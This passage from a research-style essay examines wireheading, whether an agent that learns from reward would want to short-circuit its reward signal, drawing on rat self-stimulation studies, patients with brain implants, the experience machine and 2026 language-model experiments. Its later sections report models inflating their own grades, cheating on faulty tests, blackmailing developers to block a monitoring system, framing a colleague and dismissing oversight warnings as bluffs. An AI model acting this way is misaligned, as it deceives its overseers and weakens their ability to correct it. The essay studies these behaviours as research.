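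Theorem 16 doesn't refute Southan, Ward and Semler, because it concerns what a realistic agent *would* do. Everitt and colleagues say that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since they measure performance by the agent's initial utility function, which a realistic agent maximises by definition. The hedonistic chess player also maximises its own value function, and its reasoning is flawless. If it is making a mistake, it is judging the future by the wrong function. Theorem 16 can't show that the function is wrong, because it only establishes what follows from each way of judging.

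Byrnes says he doesn't think the agent's attitude is unstable under reflection, which is likewise a claim about what the agent would do. The evidence for it is fairly good if the agent judges futures by its present values, foresees how a rewrite would change its behaviour, and isn't rewarded for having different values. Even then, the agent might risk losing its love of the button, prevent that love from changing, or preserve several other tastes alongside it.

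Gallow asks how common goal preservation would be if we knew nothing about an agent's desires. He imagines an agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible ones. If she keeps her desires, she can later choose between two outcomes, A and B. If she changes them, she will certainly choose B. She may also care about whether her desires change. Changing them leads to only one result, while keeping them lets her choose whichever of two she prefers, so she is more likely to keep them. If the values she places on these three results are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, and she keeps her desires two times out of three. With nine outcomes to choose from instead of two, she keeps them nine times out of ten.

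This is only a bias, and Gallow stresses that it depends on the decision an agent faces. We also learn little from it about an agent whose desires we already know. The desire of Byrnes's agent to press the button wasn't chosen at random, and we can estimate directly whether a given rewrite would bring more presses or fewer.

An agent can rationally hold a value even if rationality doesn't require it to keep that value. On Southan, Ward and Semler's view, means-rationality lets the agent either keep or delete its love of the button, while on their critics' view it forbids deletion in the ordinary case. Neither view gives the agent a reason to delete that love. Anyone who expects a rational agent to stop loving the button therefore has to appeal to ends-rationality, and argue that an agent that thought clearly about button presses would see they aren't worth wanting. Southan, Ward and Semler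 accept that an ends-rational agent could abandon a goal for this kind of reason. They set the case aside because the thesis they criticise usually comes with Bostrom's claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal, and on that view a superintelligent agent needn't choose its ends for reasons.

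## People offered drugs, electrodes and an experience machine

Nobody has built Byrnes's agent, but people are intelligent, learn from reward, and can find out how their own reward circuits work. Many know what cocaine does and don't want to take it.

In the 2025 exchange, Byrnes's reader took this as a sign that learning from reward can't explain all human motives, and credited evolution with the rest. Byrnes took it to suggest that such learning doesn't make a creature want its reward signal. They disagree about whether a creature that learns its motives from reward will want the reward signal once it understands what the signal is.

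Evolution matters in Byrnes's account too, because it supplied the innate drives that determine what people find rewarding. The reader thinks it also supplied a concern for reality. Testing between these views would require a creature that learns from reward, understands its reward signal, has never triggered it directly, and has inherited no concern for reality. An artificial agent could meet all four conditions. The conditional would be refuted if even one such agent understood the wiring and chose not to use it, but the reader would have a strong case if every such agent triggered its reward directly as soon as it could. People never meet the last condition, so studying them can test only parts of the dispute, such as whether knowledge alone creates a craving and how firmly people prefer real things.

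Cocaine is also a poor stand-in for the short circuit. Suppose a dose gives 10 units of reward today and takes away 1 on each of the next 20 days through poor health, lost money and trouble with the police. The total is −10, so even somebody who cared only about reward would turn it down. The short circuit has no such after-effects, so a better comparison would offer people or animals a strong reward with little harm.

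### A pedal wired to the brain

James Olds came close to this by accident. He put a rat in an open enclosure and used a hand-held button to send brief shocks through an electrode in its brain. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). The rat couldn't recognise the button as the cause, so it attributed the shock to the place.

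In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats stimulate their own brains with a lever. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, spent 75–92% of their time responding when the lever delivered current and 6–21% when it didn't, according to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*.

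Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reviewed the experiments that followed. When the pedal was unconnected, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it was under the box's only opening, and at most five times an hour after that. When the pedal was connected to a rewarding electrode, the rate rose to at least 200 an hour, and at the best brain sites it reached 7,000. At those sites the rat began searching eagerly after its first shock, and after two or three presses it settled into one or two a second. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again.

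The rats would also work for the current before getting any that day. Olds had hungry rats run a maze with a pedal at the end. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day, about 50 on the second, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave increasingly painful shocks to their feet. They endured far more pain for brain stimulation than rats endured for a meal after 24 hours without food.

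This fits Byrnes's view that a few experiences of a reward are enough to make an animal seek more. It doesn't show whether the rats valued the current or pressing a pedal that worked, because they got the current only by pressing the pedal. It also doesn't test whether understanding creates a craving, because the rats discovered the current by stepping on something.

The appeal of stimulation also depended on where the electrode was. In one early experiment, rats sought stimulation at 36 of 76 sites and avoided it at 11. One rat with a septal electrode pressed the pedal 1,000 times an hour when it had access for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. So a creature that has found its reward signal may still get tired of it.

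### What the patients asked for

In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a similar device to a 24-year-old man known as B-19. Moan and Heath (1972) say he had suicidal depression and epilepsy in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*. They aimed to change his sexual behaviour with the stimulation, an aim that is now notorious, and he was in police custody when he agreed to take part. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's report that B-19 once stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in three hours, or once every nine seconds on average. B-19 described pleasure, alertness and warmth, and protested each time Heath's team took the device away.

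A 48-year-old woman was more divided about stimulating herself. Portenoy and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, report that doctors implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She found that it also produced erotic sensations. According to an extract in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at her worst she used the stimulator all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She kept using it even though it sometimes disturbed her heartbeat. At times she begged others to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the device back.

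She also tampered with the stimulator to get a stronger current. This is closer to what Byrnes's reader feared than anything the rats did, because she altered the device instead of just using it as her doctors had set it up. But she had already felt the current by then, so her case supports the view, which Byrnes shares, that direct stimulation can capture someone who has tried it. Her pleas suggest that she still had other concerns, though the stimulation usually outweighed them.

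Pressing at a high rate doesn't prove enjoyment. Heath's earlier report on two patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, concluded that people will stimulate some regions very frequently for reasons other than pleasure.

### Wanting a taste that had always been disgusting

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish *wanting*, the pull that something exerts on behaviour, from *liking*, the pleasure it gives. They measure liking in rats by facial reactions. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they like a taste, and gape when it disgusts them. An addict may want a drug more and more without liking it any better.

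In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether an animal could come to want something it had only ever disliked. They trained 12 rats with three metal levers. When one lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a tube then squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

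The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that make the body behave as if it badly needs salt. The rats had never been in this state before. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt water. The rats went to it at once, sniffed and gnawed it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their interest in the other two levers didn't increase. Over 80% of them also showed liking reactions to the salt lever. When their sodium levels had recovered, the lever attracted them much less.

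A learner that relied only on past rewards would have gone on avoiding the lever until it had tasted the salt again and found it pleasant. Robinson and Berridge describe the result with a formula in which the body's present state adjusts the learned value. Leaving out later events, it comes to

V = r + log κ

where r is the value learned from experience and κ (kappa) represents the current state. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so only the learned value counts. As an invented example, let r be −2. If the need for salt raises κ to 1,000, then log κ is 3 (using logarithms to base 10), and V becomes +1. Multiplying −2 by a larger number would only have made the lever more repulsive.

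So an animal can want something it has never found rewarding. This is awkward for the simplest form of Byrnes's argument, in which an untried short circuit scores 0 because it has never brought a reward. But the rats already knew what the lever led to, and they came to want salt because an injection changed their bodies, not because they learned more about it.

Byrnes discusses the experiment in *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment*. On his account, the brain learns to predict specific bodily events, such as a salty taste, as well as how well things are going overall. Innate circuits then decide how to respond to these specific predictions in the body's present condition. The lever still led the rats to expect salt, but their innate circuits now treated that expectation as good news. (He also considers another explanation. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at some point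 in their lives while eating slightly salty food, and have generalised from that.)

Rats do have to try other rewards first. Byrnes contrasts the salt result with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the experimenters later made the rats thirsty instead, only those that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. Byrnes suspects the delay mattered, because he thinks predictions of bodily events fade quickly with distance. The salt arrived the moment the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to walk over to a drink.

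The button agent could therefore want the short circuit before trying it, as the rats wanted salt, if its makers gave it a component that predicts the reward signal and a fixed rule that makes such predictions attractive. Byrnes's recipe includes no such rule.

The experiment also shows that evolution can equip an animal with a want that appears fully formed in a situation the animal has never met. However, wild animals often run short of salt, so natural selection had plenty of opportunity to build that response, whereas none of their ancestors had to choose between an electrode and everything else in the world.

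### Nozick's machine

Robert Nozick described a reward with almost no side effects in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Neuroscientists offer to float you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seem to write a great novel or make a friend. You would choose your experiences in advance, and once inside you would think they were real. Nozick thought we would refuse because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just to have the experience of it.

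Most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. In Dan Weijers's *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), 84% of participants said no. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 77% said they wouldn't enter and 13% said they would.

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were simply attached to the life they had. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he told participants that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave.

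| What participants heard about their real life | Stay in the machine | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 54% |
| They are a prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

If people cared only about living in reality, they would have left in all three cases. Nearly everybody would have stayed if they cared only about keeping the life they knew, but about half were willing to give it up for a reality they knew nothing about. Attachment to the present state therefore explains much of the usual refusal, but not all of it.

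Weijers tried to remove this attachment by asking about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with most of his best experiences in the machine. A slight majority (55%) thought the machine would be best for him, whereas 84% refused it for themselves. But the questions also differ in another way. Someone could think the machine would be best for a person's well-being and still refuse it because other things matter too.

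People's choices also depend on how the experience is delivered. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, in *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018), found that 29% of participants would enter the machine, 53% would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences, and 89% would take a pill that improved their general functioning. Many people seem to object less to artificial reward than to leaving the world to get it. This agrees with Byrnes's guess in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that nearly everyone weakly wants more reward but hardly anyone cares only about reward.

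The surveys weaken the reader's argument a little, because people's concern for reality seems less fixed than one would expect if evolution had set it at a particular level. They don't show that Byrnes is right about where that concern comes from. The experience machine also deceives the senses, so it is more like the photograph over the agent's camera than the short circuit. And the people surveyed were answering a hypothetical question about a machine they had never been in.

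### Tablets that change the reward

People sometimes go beyond refusing a reward and make sure it won't reward them. An alcoholic can take disulfiram, which interferes with the breakdown of alcohol, so a drink causes flushing and nausea. A person addicted to opioids can take naltrexone, which blocks the receptors the drug acts on, so a dose has little effect. Byrnes uses both examples in the "Era of Experience" post and describes these people as, in effect, editing their own reward function to agree with their value function.

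As an invented example, suppose someone's learned value for a dose is 8, and each experience moves that value halfway towards the reward that follows. If naltrexone cuts the reward to 0, the value falls to 4 after one dose and 2 after the next. The person is acting on what they value today, tampering with their own reward to reduce it and so change what they will be drawn to next month.

People don't defend all their tastes in this way. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. The agent's attachment to pressing the button would have to be more like his love for his children than his taste in ice cream.

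He also points out that avoiding addiction seems admirable because we see it from the agent's side. A programmer who chose the reward function would worry that the agent could edit it, because the agent's eventual goals would be harder to predict.

Most of these patients have already tried the drug but still have reasons to resist it, such as wanting to keep their jobs, health or families. The button agent has no such competing wishes. Once it had tried the short circuit, only its love of pressing the button would counter the new craving, and it would have nothing like a family to give it a reason to ask for help. People's refusals to try a drug are therefore better evidence for Byrnes's claim than their recoveries are.

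A commenter on *Reward button alignment* noted that drugs usually make addicts less capable, which gives them a reason for restraint. An AI that earns reward by succeeding at difficult tasks may become more capable, so it would have no such reason. This difference makes an obsession with presses more dangerous than a human addiction. The point applies less to the short circuit, which would teach the agent nothing about writing apps.

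### Whether the arrangement would be cruel

If the comparison with addiction is a good one, it is also a reason not to build the agent. Byrnes's first thought is that the scheme is probably a mean way to treat an AI, though he finds this less clear-cut on reflection.

The difference between wanting and liking makes this harder to judge. An agent that works tirelessly for presses wants them, but we can't infer from its effort that it enjoys them. The woman with the thalamic electrode kept using it through frequent attacks of anxiety. If the agent is conscious, it might likewise be strongly driven to seek presses that give it little pleasure. Without other concerns like those that led her to ask for limits, it would ask only for more presses and might never complain.

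Byrnes expects that the arrangement can't last, and he takes some comfort in this because any moral tragedy would at least be short. But in his example the owner waits a year before pressing the button, and the recipe leaves the agent nothing else to look forward to during that year.

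## Language models that grade their own work

A language model learns to produce text by training on a huge body of human writing, and its developers usually train it further with rewards. They can let the model set its own reward by asking it to grade its work and using the grade as the reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) did this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

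They first worked out what a perfect reward-maximiser would do. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend on what the agent observes, which may differ from what is true. One manipulative action, always available, brings an average reward of 1, while honest work brings at most r, which is below 1. With a discount factor of γ, an agent that manipulates at every step gets 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works honestly for one step, and then does as well as any agent could, gets at most

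r + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r, so manipulation always gives the higher total. If r is 0.2 and γ is 0.9, the totals are 10 and 9.2.

This is the delusion box again, for an agent that is certain the box exists, and it likewise leaves open whether training produces reward-maximisers.

### The same grade, with and without a reward

Africa and Ting gave the models three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. A program scored each summary by how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

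They measured *grade inflation*, the model's average grade for itself minus its average true score. The table gives the approximate results for summaries.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | Grade inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The true score | Not applicable |
| Honest | Yes | The true score | 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | 0.92 |

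The Honest and Selfgrade models answered the same prompts and differed only in the source of their reward, so letting the model's own grade set the reward added about 0.37 to the inflation. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition.

Africa and Ting call the remaining 0.55 overconfidence, but some of that gap may come from the overlap measure, which can give a good summary a very low score if its wording differs from the reference.

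Inflation was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. Africa and Ting suggest that models turn to manipulation sooner on ambiguous tasks, where the expected reward for honest work is lower. Part of the difference also arises because a model's accuracy limits how much it can inflate its grades. Mistral got about 75% of its sums right in the Selfgrade condition, so even if it gave itself full marks on every sum, its inflation could not exceed about 0.25.

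This experiment is more like handing the agent the button in the red-button scene than leaving a bare wire within reach. In the Selfgrade condition, the reward is the grade the model gives its own work, so the model earns a high reward without changing any of the machinery. Africa and Ting call the result wireheading because the grade was supposed to measure the quality of the work.

### How grades can rise without a preference for high grades

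Suppose a model gives its summaries a grade of 0.6 half the time and 1.0 the other half, so its average reward is 0.8. The training method, REINFORCE, compares each reward with a running average of recent rewards. It makes a grade of 1.0 more likely because that is 0.2 above the average, and a grade of 0.6 less likely because that is 0.2 below. Before long the model writes 1.0 almost every time.

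REINFORCE strengthened a habit the model already had, so the model needn't have imagined a future with a high grade and judged it better than one with a low grade. REINFORCE also strengthened whatever summary came before the grade, however poor, because Africa and Ting's update covers both the summary and the grade.

Training can even lead an agent away from the highest reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents that received a reward for relieving an artificial need, up to a fixed limit, and could refill the need themselves. In both tasks, the agents finished with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it was the best policy at every setting the experimenters checked. Adding a modest penalty for refilling the need got the agents working on the task again. A perfect maximiser would have solved the task without the penalty, so calculating what maximises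 reward is an unreliable way to predict what a trained agent will do.

### What else a model learns from cheating

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues got language models to tamper with their rewards under artificial conditions, according to a summary in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026). Researchers have since studied how learning to cheat changes a model's behaviour in other situations.

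In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The model could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. The prompt hinted at how to do this. By the end of training, models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

These models also behaved worse in situations unrelated to programming tests. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its developers from introducing a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. Jose and Stastny combined such results into a score on which higher numbers mean worse behaviour, and the cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

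Other models also learned to cheat, but their prompt stated that cheating was acceptable in this case. Their scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2025, but Jose and Stastny acknowledge that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested.

In Jose and Stastny's experiment, both groups received rewards for passing the same tests by cheating, yet they behaved very differently afterwards. This is a practical example of the problem with the press and the current, where the same history of rewards fits more than one value. How the model interpreted the cheating seems to have affected its later behavior.

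Jose and Stastny also tried to change that meaning beforehand by training models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as helpful to developers. The models then spoke favourably of cheating and defended it in debate, but after learning to cheat they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated opinion of a reward may therefore be a poor predictor of how that reward will change it.

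### Following the task or the grader

A model that aims to do a task well and a model that aims to get a high score from its *grader*, the process that scores its work, behave alike as long as the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what models believe about the grader.

Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and company leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise.

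| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's beliefs about the grader affected what it did, which wouldn't have happened if it had cared only about finishing the task. It also broke the promise less often when leadership wanted completion, whereas it would have broken it more often if it had cared only about its developers' wishes. Both versions predate o3's safety training.

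Models that had learned to cheat were also more responsive to the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues used documents to tell copies of gpt-oss-120b that the grader preferred one of two equally good ways to write a piece of code, and that somebody else preferred the other. Swapping the two preferences changed the original model's choices by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, the change rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to perform them.

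Cheating and attention to the grader can occur separately. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model might always mark difficult tests to be skipped without ever thinking about reward. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI report finding the reverse. During part of its training, o3 reasoned more and more about how tasks were scored, while its rate of successful cheating stayed very low.

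There is good evidence that this model's interest in the grader grew, though the evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Why the model follows the grader is much less clear. It might value approval for its own sake, or want a good score so that training won't change some other goal. Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish these motives.

*a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a test in which o3 was told to give one kind of number but was also given a hint that another kind would earn the reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version did. When the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning if it exploited the hint, the late version sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff and exploited the hint anyway. A researcher commenting below the post concluded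 of the model's motive that "we can't tell what it is".

Investigators for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents involved in a July 2026 incident seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how their evaluation was scored.

A model that values reward for its own sake could value different parts of the process. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* distinguishes wanting a grader to assign a high score from wanting the training update that follows. With the red button, this is roughly the difference between wanting the owner's approval and wanting the 1 to reach the learning process. The essay proposes finding out what models want by offering them real choices and keeping the promises made to them. When its author tried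 this with Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having such preferences, and he wasn't sure how far to believe the denials.

### Why the button agent is different

Byrnes's claim is about an agent that imagines a future and scores it with a learned value function. Language models usually have no separate component for scoring imagined futures. The running average in Africa and Ting's experiment is a single number that is not used to choose an answer. The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* learned by PPO, a method that trains a value function but normally uses it only to adjust the agent's habits, not to compare plans.

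Most language models also stop learning from reward once people start using them, whereas the button agent keeps learning. Whether such a model treats a video of a press as a real press or ignores it, it will keep doing so until its developers train it again.

More important, the self-grading models had already received reward for giving themselves high grades. Their inflated grades support Byrnes's claim that an agent comes to favour a short circuit after experiencing it. They aren't evidence of how an agent would judge a short circuit it has never tried.

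A language model's refusal to take the short circuit wouldn't settle much either. Human writing contains many warnings about drugs and stories about people who preferred real life to a pleasant illusion, so the model might be repeating an attitude it learned from us. Byrnes's reader suspected something similar about evolution and culture.

### Offering the wire for the first time

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published the direct test. It would take an agent that understands the circuit and has received rewards only through button presses, and give it its first chance to short the wire.

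Experimenters could build a small model-based agent in a simulated room and let it learn about electricity from lamps and bells, with no access to human writing. They would then follow Byrnes's recipe to train it with the button, and keep it away from its own reward wire.

Before offering the short circuit, experimenters would have to check that the agent understood it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) shows how easily a test can mislead without this check. Çağatan and Zhao put language models into simple worlds drawn with text characters, one of which contained a square that could interrupt the agent. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent safety score because it mistook the square for an object to collect and walked straight onto it. So before the button agent is offered the short circuit, its world model should already predict that joining the wires will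 produce a stream of 1s.

The agent must also be making a choice, not just repeating what it has done before. Çağatan and Zhao found that models trained with rewards kept doing what worked early on and never discovered better options. An agent that had only ever earned presses might leave the wire alone for the same reason. To rule this out, the experimenters could make the button and the wire equally easy to reach by routes the agent had never taken, and switch off random exploration. Only its first choice would count, because the reward from a short circuit would change its values.

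Researchers could then offer the agent a choice between three presses and some number of pulses through the shorted wire, varying the number of pulses. An agent that values only presses will refuse any number of pulses. If copies of the agent refuse 30 pulses but accept 40, and the agent simply adds up values, a pulse is worth between 0.075 (3/40) and 0.1 (3/30) of a press. Each offer should go to a fresh copy that has never felt a pulse.

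A refusal could still mean either that the agent sees no value in the pulses, or that it values them but fears losing the button or coming to value short circuits. The experimenters could tell these explanations apart by offering a few pulses that leave the button working and then erasing whatever the agent learns from them. If the agent's world model predicts all this correctly, an agent that values only presses should be indifferent to the offer, while one that also values the current should accept.

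For comparison, a second agent with the same world model would choose plans by adding up predicted rewards. It should short the wire at the first opportunity, unless something is wrong with the set-up. If it shorted the wire and the button agent refused, the difference would have to come from how the two agents score the future, since both would know the same things about the wire.
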